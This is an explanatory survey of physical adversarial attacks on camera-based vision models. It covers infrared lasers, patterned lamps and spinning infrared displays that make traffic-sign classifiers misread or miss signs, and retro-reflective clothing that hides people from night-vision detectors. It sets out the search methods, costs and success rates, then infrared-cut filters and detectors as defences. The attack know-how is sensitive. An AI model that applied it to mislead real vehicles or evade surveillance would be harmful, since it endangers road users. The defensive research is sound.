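# Fooling camera-based AI detectors with infrared light, viewing angle and screen capture, and how to test for it

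## How a camera turns light into a detection, and where this can go wrong

A physical adversarial attack makes a vision model err by changing the scene, the light that falls on it or the camera's optics, without touching the digital file. The systems at risk include cars that read road signs, surveillance cameras that pick out people, phones that check faces, and software that sorts AI-generated pictures from photographs. Many use a detector, a model that decides whether something, such as a person or an AI-generated picture, is present in an image. Others use a classifier, which assumes that there is something to name and picks a label for it. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) surveys 94 physical attacks on tasks ranging from traffic sign recognition to depth estimation.

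### From the light source to the label

*Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022) reports that about 43% of the sunlight that reaches the ground is visible and 52% is infrared. When sunlight hits a stop sign, the paint absorbs some wavelengths and reflects others. A rough surface scatters the reflected light in all directions, but a smooth or wet one sends much of it in a single direction, as a mirror does, so the light a camera receives depends on the camera's position.

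The lens focuses this light on a sensor, a grid of silicon photodiodes whose current rises roughly in proportion to the light. Silicon responds to wavelengths of up to about 1,100 nanometres, while people see only up to about 700. To keep colours natural, most colour cameras have an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor that blocks near-infrared light and passes visible light. A mosaic of tiny colour filters behind it, usually two green for every red and every blue, lets each photodiode measure one colour. Charge builds up in the photodiodes during the exposure. Many sensors expose their rows one after another, which makes them vulnerable to flickering lamps. An image processor then fills in the two colours that each pixel lacks, balances the colours and adjusts the brightness.

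The image then goes to the model. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two common designs for reading traffic signs. In a one-stage system, a single detector finds the sign and labels it with a score, such as "stop" at 0.95. A two-stage system first finds and crops anything that looks like a sign, and a classifier then divides its confidence among the possible labels. In the paper's illustration, "stop" gets 0.65, "yield" 0.2 and a 25 mph limit 0.1. A threshold turns a score into a decision, so an attacker only has to move the score across the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a detector reports a sign that it scores at 0.51 but not one that it scores at 0.49, although the two images may hardly differ.

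Thermal cameras detect infrared that ordinary silicon sensors do not respond to. Near-infrared, light of roughly 700 to 1,000 nanometres, behaves much like visible light. It comes from the sun or a lamp and bounces off the object, and an ordinary silicon sensor records it. Thermal infrared has wavelengths about ten times as long (8,000 to 14,000 nanometres in the cameras that Li and colleagues describe), and warm objects give it off themselves. In a typical thermal camera, the radiation heats a small absorber at each pixel, and the camera measures the resulting change in electrical resistance. The beam of an 850 or 940 nanometre security lamp therefore does not show up on a thermal camera, though the lamp's warm housing may. A warm body looks dark in near-infrared unless something lights it.

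### The pixel equation

For an ordinary camera, one formula covers most of the chain up to the model:

p_c = g( t · ∫ E(λ) R(λ) F(λ) Q_c(λ) dλ )

Here p_c is the value that the camera stores for one pixel in colour channel c (red, green or blue), and λ is the wavelength. The integral adds up the light that gets through every stage, across all wavelengths. Finlayson and Zhu (2020) use the same integral in *Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras More Colorimetric*. They explain that a filter passes a fixed share of the light at each wavelength, so that share multiplies the sensor's sensitivity. Outside the integral, exposure time scales the light and a response curve turns it into a stored value. This part follows the model in *Comprehensive Modeling of Camera Spectral and Color Behavior*, which Abeysekera, Kuang and Ooi (2025) fitted to a webcam.

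| Term | What it stands for | Attacks that change it |
|---|---|---|
| E(λ) | Light that falls on the surface | Infrared lamps and lasers, projectors, shadows |
| R(λ) | Share of that light that the surface reflects | Stickers, paint, printed clothing, masks |
| F(λ) | Share that the filters in front of the sensor pass | Coloured film on the lens |
| Q_c(λ) | Sensitivity of channel c, including its colour filter | None from outside: the factory fixes it |
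| t | Exposure time | Bright lights that make the camera shorten the exposure; flickering lamps, whose effect depends on it |
| g | Response curve from light to stored value, with a ceiling at 255 | Glare that drives pixels to the ceiling |

Some attacks don't fit in a single row of the table. A new viewing angle leaves the terms for a matte surface mostly unchanged, but it changes which parts of the object land on which pixels and which parts are hidden from the camera. Recapture, which means photographing or scanning a picture that is on a screen, on a wall or on paper, can replace the scene, since a screen supplies its own light in place of the product E · R. Holding a screen up to a face camera has the same effect and is one kind of presentation attack, which means showing a biometric camera anything other than a live, undisguised face.

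The formula is also a simplification. *Differentiable Sensor Layouts for End-to-End Learning of Task-Specific Camera Parameters* (2023) gives a fuller version that also integrates over the direction of the light, the area of the pixel and the time within the exposure. A formula that leaves out the pixel's area and its neighbours cannot describe moiré, the coarse bands that appear when a screen's pixel grid nearly matches the camera's. Abeysekera and colleagues add a colour-mapping step, leave out noise, and still find that their model fits badly once a pixel saturates. They also photographed one scene with six cameras and got six different levels of brightness, so an attack tuned to one camera may lose some of its effect on another.

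### What the infrared-cut filter does

Light from two sources adds up. Park and Kang (2016), in *Color Restoration of RGBN Multispectral Filter Array Sensor Images*, accordingly write each channel of an unfiltered camera as a visible part plus a near-infrared part. Suppose that daylight gives a pixel on the sign a value of 100, on a linear scale of 0 to 255, and that an infrared lamp adds 80. The unfiltered camera records 180. Behind a filter that passes 1% of near-infrared the lamp adds 80 × 0.01 = 0.8, and the camera records 100.8, or 101 after rounding. To get the 80 units back, the attacker would need a lamp a hundred times as strong. (In a real image file the numbers do not add this neatly, because g bends the scale.)

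Exposure time multiplies both the visible and infrared parts of the pixel value. If t doubled, the unfiltered pixel would reach 200 + 160 = 360 but be capped at 255, while the filtered pixel would reach 201.6. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison physically by filming a rotating infrared display in front of a traffic sign, using the same type of sensor with and without the filter. Two classifiers mislabelled every unfiltered image and labelled every filtered one correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%.

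People see little or none of this light, but it has a colour in a picture taken without an infrared-blocking filter. This is partly because the camera's colour filters separate red, green and blue only within the visible range. According to the cinema-camera maker RED, the red filters pass somewhat more light between 700 and 800 nanometres than the green and blue ones, so light from this band looks reddish. Above 800 nanometres all three pass about the same amount, and Park and Kang treat that light as an equal addition to every channel, which lowers the saturation without changing the hue. By their formula, a red patch with the values (120, 40, 40) has a saturation of 0.40. If infrared light adds 80 to each channel, the camera records the same patch as (200, 120, 120), a pale pink with a saturation of 0.18.

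A lamp at 850 or 940 nanometres looks grey in night surveillance footage. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024) attributes this to the near-identical sensitivity of the three colour channels at these wavelengths. Similar sensitivity alone does not explain the magenta that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) recorded in *I Can See the Light* when they pointed lamps of both wavelengths at two ordinary image sensors. The 860-nanometre display that Kühr and colleagues built also looked magenta.

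The most likely explanation is the image processing. Green pixels usually respond most strongly to daylight, so the processor multiplies red and blue by larger factors to make white paper look white. With illustrative factors of 2 for red, 1 for green and 1.6 for blue, a value of 80 in every channel becomes 160, 80 and 128, a shade of magenta. *How does IR light influence camera color reproduction?*, a guide from the camera manufacturer Adimec, shows how colours go wrong when a camera without the filter keeps a white balance meant for one with it. The effect can be large. In one picture from an unfiltered sky camera described in *WAHRSIS* (2016), 24.5% of the red values had hit the limits of the scale before the builders corrected the white balance.

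*Ubiquitous Metadata* (2024) reports that almost all commercial cameras have an infrared-blocking filter. The main reason to omit it is to improve night vision, since the filter blocks light that the sensor could use in the dark. Sato and colleagues report that some production vehicles omit it for this reason, and Wang and colleagues also mention its cost to carmakers. Adimec lists three options for designers: a filter that slides aside after dark, a fixed filter that passes a chosen infrared band, or, where moving parts are unwelcome, no filter. *Improving Visual Feature Extraction in Glacial Environments* (2019) notes that many machine-vision cameras also ship without one. It is hard to establish how common unfiltered cameras are on the road because manufacturers seldom publish this detail, but Sato and colleagues believe that the Tesla Model 3 has them.

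### Editing pixels and changing the world

In older work on fooling vision models, the attacker edits the image file by adding a change δ, too small for anyone to notice, to an image x. Guesmi and colleagues define the task as finding the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where f is the model. One common measure of the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel. Under a bound of 8 units, a pixel with a value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The attacker sets every pixel separately, and one popular explanation for why this works is that many small changes in the same direction add up inside the model, though researchers have not settled the matter.

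An attacker has no such control over what a camera records. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* that the sensor may not register small changes at all. Changes it does register shift to other pixels when the distance or angle changes, and fade or brighten with the light. Physical attackers therefore make large changes, and are limited instead by how much of a sign they can cover, which colours a printer can reproduce, and whether a passer-by would find the result strange. The pixel bound is a stand-in for what people can see, but it doesn't work as one for infrared. The lamp in the example above exceeds a bound of 8 units tenfold, yet the sign looks normal to a driver.

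### Goals, knowledge and success

Attackers may want different errors. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, an altering attack makes it give an object the wrong label, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that isn't there. An altering attack is targeted if it must produce one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label counts.

They also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's structure and parameters, and can calculate how a change to any pixel would move the output. A black-box attack does without the internals and relies on the model's outputs or on a substitute model, in the hope that whatever fools the substitute will fool the target. (Guesmi and colleagues call the use of a substitute's results against other models "grey-box", a word that Fang and colleagues use for partial knowledge of the target.)

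These labels describe what the attacker knows about the model, but in a physical attack, knowledge of the camera also matters. The black-box attacker in Kühr and colleagues' study knows nothing about the model's weights but knows whether the car's cameras lack an infrared-cut filter. The attacker in Sato and colleagues' study can buy a similar camera to study and can read the confidence scores of similar models, but does not know the exposure settings of the victim's camera.

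Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect, so it depends on what counts as a trial and as the intended effect. Kühr and colleagues film for 30 seconds and report the share of frames that the classifier gets wrong. Such a clip might have 900 frames, 450 of them misclassified. A car that pools its readings over time may still recognise the sign if errors alternate with correct answers, but it may well drive past if the errors fill the last 15 seconds of the approach. The success rate per frame is 50% in both cases, while the rate per drive could be anything from 0 to 100%.

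In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it from 100 different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. The success rate is therefore 82% if the intended effect is the label "rifle" (a targeted attack) and 98% if it is any wrong label (an untargeted attack). A success rate means little without a control, which here was a printed turtle without the pattern. The classifier recognised it as a turtle every time.

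### Expectation over transformation

To find a pattern that would work from many sides, Athalye and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation. An ordinary digital attack looks for the change that works best on one fixed image. Theirs looks for the change with the best average effect over randomly drawn viewing conditions:

maximise over x′: 𝔼_τ∼T [ log P(y* | τ(x′)) − w · d(τ(x′), τ(x)) ]

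Here x is the original pattern, x′ is the altered one, and y* is the label the attacker wants. T is a range of viewing conditions with a probability for each, and τ is one draw from it, with a particular angle, distance, brightness and amount of camera noise. τ(x′) is the picture the model would receive under those conditions, and P is the probability the model gives to y*. The distance d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, the weight w sets how much that difference counts, and 𝔼 is the average over all draws. At each step the computer draws a fresh batch of conditions, simulates the pictures, works out which change to the pattern would raise the average, and makes a small change in that direction.

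A toy case with three equally likely conditions shows why the average matters. Leave d aside, and let the probability of the wanted label be as follows:

| | Front view | From the side | Dim light | Average of log P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.00 |
| Pattern B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.43 |

Optimising for the front view alone selects pattern A, which fails in the other two conditions. Optimising the average selects B, which never scores as high as A does from the front but produces the wanted label in all three conditions. The logarithm helps because it heavily penalises probabilities near zero, so a pattern cannot make up for two failures with one high score.

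In simulation, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of cases on average for 1,000 flat images, each tested under 1,000 random conditions. For 200 simulated solid objects the average was 83.4%, with a wide spread between objects. The wider the range of conditions, the larger the change to the pattern generally had to be. T is always the attacker's guess at real-world conditions. For the printed objects, Athalye and colleagues had to include errors in the printer's colours in T, as well as light and camera noise. Even so, the classifier gave the target label "espresso" to a patterned baseball in only 59% of cases.

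The calculation as they ran it requires white-box access because it traces the effect of each change through the model. The averaging can be done without that access. Kühr and colleagues simulated their infrared display at many positions on a sign, varied brightness, size and perspective at random, and counted how often a classifier erred at each position. They then placed the real display where the count was highest.

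## Infrared light projected onto traffic signs

A driver who sees stickers on a stop sign, or a picture projected onto it, can take over from the car. Infrared light removes this safeguard because the driver sees an ordinary sign, while a camera without an infrared-cut filter records a bright patch on it.

In an early attack, published in 2021, Wang and colleagues shone infrared lamps straight into the camera of a Tesla Model 3, which then reported a red traffic light where there was none. They also caused errors in the position estimate of a separate industrial driving platform. Such a system picks distinctive points in one frame, finds them again in the next, and uses their shift to calculate how far the car has moved. An infrared lamp is bright enough to become one of these points, so the estimated path bends when the attacker moves the lamp or turns it off. Few drivers would notice the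 light. Of 200 people surveyed, 7 could see light with a wavelength above 780 nanometres, and none could see light above 900.

The difficulty is keeping the beam on a small lens in a moving car. Three later teams instead projected infrared light onto traffic signs, which don't move.

### A laser spot in the right place

Sato and colleagues shone an infrared laser at stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Their attack is untargeted, and it also succeeds if the system fails to detect the sign. The laser makes a plain round spot, so the attacker chooses only the spot's horizontal and vertical position, its diameter and the laser's power.

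Testing every combination on a real sign would take far too long, so the team searched in simulation. Laser light is hard to simulate because its waves are in step with one another. When a rough surface scatters them, they reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others, and the camera records a grainy pattern called speckle. The team photographed a sign with and without the laser, at a range of powers and spot sizes, and subtracted one picture from the other to isolate what the laser had added. Averaging photographs of a weak and a strong spot to get a medium one would blur the grain, so they filled the gaps between measurements with a neural network designed to generate the in-between frames of slow-motion video. They could then paste a spot of any size and power onto a clean photograph of the sign.

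The search looks for the four numbers that leave the model least confident in the correct label:

minimise over a, b, D, P: 𝔼_τ∼T [ s( τ( I + Δ(a, b, D, P) ) ) ]

Here I is the clean photograph, Δ is the change that a spot at position (a, b) with diameter D and power P makes to it, and s is the model's confidence in the correct label. The average over τ is expectation over transformation again, this time with random noise, brightness, rotation and shear. The attacker needs only the confidence scores, so this is a black-box attack. The search algorithm tries some combinations of a, b, D and P, separates the better results from the worse, and then samples from the regions where the better ones cluster. With only four numbers to set, it usually finds the best combination.

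Optimising the spot makes the attack more effective on most models. In *WIP*, an early account of the same attack, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues compared optimised spots with spots they had aimed by hand at random parts of the sign. The random spots fooled the classifier in 6.75% of frames for the stop sign and 34% for the speed limit sign, while the optimised spots fooled it in 100% of frames for both. In the full study, however, a randomly placed spot defeated one of the detectors on the speed limit sign every time.

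Sato and colleagues tested both common designs for reading signs. They ran complete one-stage detectors, but for two-stage systems they cropped the sign by hand and tested only the classifier, so the two-stage results assume that the first stage has already found the sign. Indoors, with the camera 3 metres away, the optimised spot succeeded in 100% of trials against every model. It also succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials on each of four infrared-sensitive cameras: two made for vehicles (one with its filter removed), a hobbyist's camera module and a webcam.

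The attack worked under more conditions on the white speed limit sign than on the red stop sign. The laser's purplish speckle stands out much more against white than against red. On the speed limit sign, the attack worked at every indoor light level from 50 to 300 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface; an office has a few hundred), but on the stop sign its success dropped sharply above 230 lux. An attack built on a simple classifier for US signs carried over to three other model architectures when the target was the speed limit sign, but to none of them when it was the stop sign.

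The attack's success also depended on distance. A spot tuned for a camera 6 metres from the stop sign fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on everyday objects, in every trial at 6 metres and in none at 4, 5 or 7. The researchers suspect that this detector is harder to fool because it finds and labels a sign in a single step and so takes more of the picture into account. But it would be a poor replacement for a specialised model because it cannot read speed limits.

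Outdoors, a car with a camera behind the windscreen approached the sign from 12 metres away at up to 13 km/h. The success rate here is the share of frames that the classifier got wrong. With the main test camera, it was at least 99% for the speed limit sign, by day and by night, and 80.5 to 100% for the stop sign. At 13 km/h a car covers 12 metres in about 3.3 seconds, so a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 100 frames. At 50 km/h it would record only 26. Safety and the size of the test site kept the team from driving faster.

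Daylight is a stricter limit on the attack. Sato and colleagues ran their daytime tests at 982 lux, the light level of a dull day, and still had to place the laser closer to the sign than at night. Direct sunlight can reach 100,000 lux. They did not test in strong sunshine and doubt the attack would work there without a much more dangerous laser.

They also had little control over which mistake the classifier made. In the night drives, one classifier misread the speed limit sign in every frame at all three speeds, but never as the sign the simulation had predicted.

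### Why a chosen error is harder than any error

A car that misreads a stop sign as a 50 km/h limit may not slow down, as it might for a yield sign. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) aimed to control which wrong label the sign received. Instead of using a laser, they shone an infrared lamp through a patterned film onto the sign, with equipment that cost less than $50.

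Their two loss functions show why choosing the label is harder. Write f_i for the score that the classifier gives to label i, s for the true label and t for the label the attacker wants:

- Any wrong label: L = f_s − (the highest score among all labels other than s)
- One chosen label: L = (the highest score among all labels other than t) − f_t

The attack succeeds when L falls below zero. Suppose that under attack a classifier gives "stop" a score of 0.40, "yield" 0.45 and "50 km/h" 0.15. If the attacker accepts any error, L = 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05 and the attack has succeeded. If the attacker needs "50 km/h", L = 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 and the attack is still far from succeeding, because the score for "50 km/h" must exceed those of the true label and every other wrong label. The German sign collection that Zimmer and colleagues used has 43 classes, so an untargeted attack can succeed with any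 of 42 wrong labels.

A round spot offers too few choices for this. The patterned film divides the picture into a 16 by 16 grid of squares, each of which can block the infrared light or let it through, giving 2^256 possible patterns. The search starts with a random set of dark squares and repeatedly swaps some of them for others, keeping a swap only if it lowers L. It begins by replacing half the squares at a time and ends by replacing one. Like Sato and colleagues' method, it needs only the classifier's scores.

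The simulation also has to predict what colour the lit parts of the sign will have in the picture. Zimmer and colleagues first adjust the photographs to a common brightness, then calculate each colour channel as

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c × VIS_r

VIS_c is the channel's value without the lamp, VIS_r is the red channel's value, and ρ_c is a share measured by photographing signs with the lamp on and off. The share is largest for red. It shrinks as daylight increases, because the lamp's output stays the same while the surroundings get brighter.

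With illustrative shares of 0.4 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.2 for blue, a white patch at (180, 180, 180) becomes (252, 198, 216), which is clearly pink. A black digit at (20, 20, 20) becomes (28, 22, 24) and looks much the same. The lamp tints the pale areas, while the blocked squares keep their normal colour and stand out. In the physical tests, the team checked that the lamp did not change the label when there was no pattern in front of it.

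To validate the formula, the researchers compared simulated infrared pictures with photographs of signs under a real infrared lamp. The search for an attack pattern succeeded on 88 to 94% of the simulated pictures and on all the real ones, so the simulation seems to slightly underestimate how well the attack works.

The attack works much better when the two signs are similar. In simulation at 10 lux, close to darkness, it turned lower German speed limits into the highest one in 99.9% of cases and higher limits into the lowest one in 96.1%, but a stop sign into a speed limit in only 76.4%. The attack also fails much more often in bright light. At 2,000 lux, the version that lowers the speed limit still worked in about 92% of cases, but by 5,000 lux the figure was 41% or less.

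The physical tests used ten patterns for each of five goals, at about 1,000 lux. With a stationary camera indoors, every pattern worked. The researchers then moved the camera to distances of 4 to 9 metres and to three positions across the lane, with viewing angles between about 10° and 27°. Success averaged over 90% at almost all of these positions. It dipped at one steep angle, where less reflected light reached the camera, and further back on the side nearest the sign, where the lamp's glare was stronger. Nine out of ten patterns also worked on a second type of camera, one used in vehicles.

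In the drives, a car approached from 30 metres away at 10 and 30 km/h. A trial is one pattern in the outdoor column for a stationary camera and one frame in the columns for driving:

| Goal of the attack | Stationary, outdoors | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
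| Any wrong label | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The untargeted attack did worse on the road than some of the targeted ones, but each row of the table uses a different set of signs, so this does not show that targeting is easier. In one drive, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 162 of 163 frames, so a car that waits for several frames to agree would gain little protection.

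The attacker does not need access to the car's model. In simulation, patterns designed to fool the simplest of four classifiers also fooled the other three in about 63% of cases on average. That test was untargeted, meaning any wrong label counted as a success. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label are likely to transfer less well.

### A spinning display and the length of an exposure

Both of these attacks leave a fixed pattern on the sign for every passing car. Kühr and colleagues built a display that an attacker could switch on for one car and off for the next. It is a small fan with infrared lamps along its blades, mounted in front of the sign. The spinning blades are nearly transparent while the lamps are off. Turning the lamps on produces a bright disc, or a pair of wedges if they flash in time with the rotation.

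A camera records the full shape only if its exposure lasts for at least one turn:

t_exp ≥ 1 / f_rot

Here t_exp is the exposure time and f_rot is the number of turns per second. At 30 turns a second, the exposure must last at least 33 milliseconds, which is the longest exposure possible for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. If the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the fan makes only 0.3 of a turn, and each blade lights up 108 of the 360 degrees. Two identical blades could fill a plain disc in half a turn, so the condition is a little too strict for that shape. In daylight an exposure may last 1 millisecond or less, and the fan would need at least 1,000 turns a second, or 60,000 a minute. Kühr and colleagues therefore restrict the attack to twilight and night.

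They chose the position of the display by simulating it on two classifiers, then tested the resulting pictures on 12 models in all. Seven had been trained on German signs and five on general collections of pictures. A trial is one frame of a 30-second clip. These are the success rates of the full disc on the stop sign for six of the models:

| Model | Trained on | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
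| ResNet-50 (used to place the display) | German signs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small (used to place the display) | German signs | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | German signs | 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base | German signs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| YOLO11 | Everyday objects | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | Everyday objects | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack gets stronger with distance, probably because a distant sign covers few pixels, so the glare hides more of its lettering. Many of the models recover at 5 metres, but that may be too late. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in 0.36 seconds and needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road even if it brakes at once.

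As a control, the fan was spun with its lamps off, and the two classifiers used for placement read the stop sign correctly in every frame. With the lamps on but the display in a position that was poor according to the simulation, the disc fooled ResNet-50 in 1% of frames at 5 metres and 100% at 20 metres. Good placement therefore matters most at close range.

At night, with car headlights on the sign, the full disc fooled both classifiers in every frame at 10 metres and beyond. The two-wedge pattern fooled ConvNeXt small in 97% of frames at 15 metres in the earlier indoor tests, but in only 0.2% at night. Kühr and colleagues attribute this failure to the exposure condition, which the camera did not meet in those clips.

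They also drove towards a 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park, at no more than 10 km/h, with a smaller display. Over five drives and seven models, the share of misread frames ranged from 23 to 98%. ConvNeXt base and ResNet-50 misread the fewest, and the other five models misread at least 58% of frames in every drive.

None of the three teams tested the sign-reading system of a commercial car. They filmed with cameras similar to those in cars and ran the images through research models they had trained or downloaded. A real car's response to a misread sign also depends on other software, some of which stores signs detected earlier.

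### What an infrared-cut filter costs

The simplest defence is to block the infrared light with a filter, and the one Kühr and colleagues tried stopped their attack completely. A filter works with any model and can be used without knowing the details of the attack, so it should also stop the laser and the patterned lamp.

One drawback is poorer night vision. Zimmer and colleagues warn that lane markings would be harder to pick out, though none of these papers measures the loss. Zimmer's team and Wang's team both cite the expense of fitting several filters to each of hundreds of thousands of cars. This argument looks weaker, because neither team gives the price of a filter and almost every ordinary camera already contains one.

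A filter that slides aside after dark would preserve the camera's night vision but offer little protection against these attacks, because those are the hours when the spinning display works and the laser needs the least power. Zimmer and colleagues also tried covering the sign with a film that absorbs infrared light, but the film made the sign considerably harder to recognise in normal daylight.

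Such a filter would not stop a display that uses visible light. Kühr and colleagues built such a display, and its blue, cyan and magenta discs fooled the classifier in every frame at all distances. However, drivers can see the discs, so this version lacks the main advantage of infrared.

### Detecting the traces

Each team also wrote software to detect its own attack. Sato and colleagues' detector picks out regions of the sign in the colours that the laser produces on that camera, then checks for the speckle by testing whether brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel. It raises an alarm if more than 1% of the region is speckled.

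Zimmer and colleagues use a general model to divide a picture into separate areas, and treat the sign as attacked if the number of areas exceeds a threshold. An ordinary sign has a border, a background and a few characters, and the projected squares add many more areas.

Kühr and colleagues look for glare with a magenta edge. They find areas where all three colour channels are at their maximum, then check whether very high values are more common in red and blue than in green among the surrounding pixels.

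| Detector | Conditions | Attacked images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Day | 96% | 2.7% |
| Sato and colleagues | Night | 92% | 6.7% |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Stationary camera | 98% | 0% |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Moving car | 75% | 3.4% |
| Kühr and colleagues | Eight sets of tests | 55–99% | Almost none |

Sato and colleagues summarise their result as 96% true positives and 6.7% false positives, which combines the higher true-positive rate, from the day, with the higher false-positive rate, from the night. The samples were small, with 75 attacked and 75 clean images for each time of day. At the night-time rate, a car that checked one picture of each of 100 ordinary signs would raise about seven false alarms.

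Zimmer and colleagues report an F1 score of 99% for the stationary camera and 85% for the moving car. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It can be high even for a poor detector when most of the test images are attacks. The stationary set had 400 attack images and 54 clean ones, and the driving set had 1,158 and 476. A detector that flagged every image as an attack would score 94% on the stationary set and 83% on the driving set, so the reported 85% is barely better than flagging everything. The table gives a fairer view, since it shows that the detector flagged almost no clean driving images but missed a quarter of the attacks. The team also used the same test images to help choose its thresholds, and chose a different one for each setting (22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the car), so the results on new roads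 could be worse.

Kühr and colleagues ran by far the largest test, with over 180,000 images. Their detector raised only two false alarms on about 27,000 clean images. It did worst on the 20-centimetre display, where it missed 45% of attacked frames. It also relies on how one particular sensor renders infrared light, so it would need new measurements for another sensor.

None of the three papers reports an adaptive attack on its detector, although Sato and colleagues decided against earlier detection methods because adaptive attacks generally defeat them. Zimmer and colleagues point out that their lamp, unlike a laser, produces no strong speckle, so a speckle detector should miss it. They did not test this because they did not have the code. An attacker who knows that Zimmer and colleagues' own detector counts shapes could similarly look for a pattern with fewer of them. In their simulations,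 using fewer squares made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

More general defences did not do well either. Zimmer and colleagues tried blurring the image before classification and training the model on attacked examples. In simulation, these measures lowered the untargeted attack's success rate from 95% to between 62% and 68%. A defence with a mathematical guarantee against small patches also failed against Sato and colleagues' laser spots.

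### Which cars lack a filter

This attack works only on cars whose cameras let infrared light through, and there is little direct evidence about which cars do. In their conference slides, Sato and colleagues say they confirmed that one commercially available car, which they do not name, has no infrared filter.

The evidence that the Tesla Model 3's cameras have no infrared filter is indirect. Sato and colleagues write that the cameras have none, citing Wang and colleagues, who got a reaction from the car with infrared lamps. The reaction proves that some infrared light reached the sensor, but not that there was no filter. A lamp pointed straight into a lens is far brighter than its reflection from a sign, so a weak filter might let enough of its light through.

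Zimmer and colleagues name Mobileye and Mercedes as makers of infrared-sensitive systems, based on published material and without examining a car. They reported their findings to Mobileye, Mercedes, Tesla and the sensor makers Sony and OnSemi.

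## People and cars seen by night-vision and thermal cameras

During the day, a typical surveillance camera has an infrared-cut filter over its sensor, which the sign-reading cameras lacked. After dark, the camera moves the filter aside and lights the scene with its own near-infrared lamps, usually at about 850 nanometres, and the picture turns grey.

Much of the pattern on people's clothes disappears too. Nearly all the light now has one wavelength and there is no filter in the way, so the integral in the pixel equation shrinks to roughly a single product:

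p ≈ g( t · E · R(850) · Q(850) )

In *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, Niu and colleagues show that materials that reflect very different shares of visible light often have nearly the same R(850), the share of 850-nanometre light that a surface reflects. For example, a black shirt might reflect 5% of visible light and a white shirt 80%, while at 850 nanometres they reflect 60% and 75%. The white shirt would then be 16 times as bright as the black one by day but only 1.25 times as bright at night. A printed pattern that fools a detector by day may therefore look almost blank at night.

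Conversely, two materials that both look black to the eye can appear white and black in a night-vision image. Niu and colleagues used this difference to build a hiding attack.

### A pattern that appears only at night

Retro-reflective material sends light back towards its source. Surveillance cameras usually have their lamps around the lens, so the returning light enters the lens and saturates the pixels. If the camera then shortens its exposure, the rest of the picture gets darker. Other materials reflect little near-infrared light and look black. An attacker can combine the two kinds of material to make a person appear as a patchwork of black and white.

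To choose the patchwork, Niu and colleagues divided a 3D model of the body into 31 parts. In the version that worked best, the head was always black and each of the other 30 parts could be black or white, which gives about a billion patterns. They generated 428 bodies in poses from a motion-capture library, rendered each from 25 camera positions and pasted the figures onto real night-time backgrounds. They set aside a fifth of the renderings for testing.

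The search used a genetic algorithm that handled 1,000 patterns at a time. If c_i is the detector's average confidence that it sees a person wearing pattern i, the chance of copying that pattern into the next round is

P_i = f_i / Σ_j f_j, where f_i = (c_max − c_i) / (c_max − c_min)

If three patterns have average confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their f values are 0, 0.5 and 1, and their chances are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The algorithm then swaps sections between pairs of patterns and occasionally flips one part from black to white. The attack is black-box.

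The target was YOLOv5, a widely used one-stage detector. The team tested its standard version and one that they had retrained on 13,000 near-infrared frames of 13 people. In simulation, where a trial is one rendered picture, the success rates were:

| Pattern on the body | Standard detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 0.7% | 75.9% |
| All white except the head | 23.2% | 58.4% |
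| Random | 12.9% | 79.8% |
| Optimised | 56.2% | 94.1% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that training on near-infrared pictures makes a detector more fragile, because those pictures vary so little. But the retrained detector missed four out of five figures with a random pattern, so it may simply have failed to recognise flat, computer-drawn figures as people. The results don't include a simulated figure in ordinary clothes, which would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

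For the real trials the team put the materials on clothing, photographed people from all sides and ran the standard detector. A trial here is one person in one photograph:

| Distance | Ordinary clothes: detected | All white: attack success | Optimised: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 32.6% | 76.2% |
| 4 m | 98.8% | 33.7% | 91.2% |
| 5 m | 96.3% | 28.3% | 96.4% |
| Average | 98.4% | 31.5% | 87.9% |

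The all-white control shows that glare alone does not explain the result. It is also a fairly strict control, because all-white figures were more effective than random ones against this detector in simulation.

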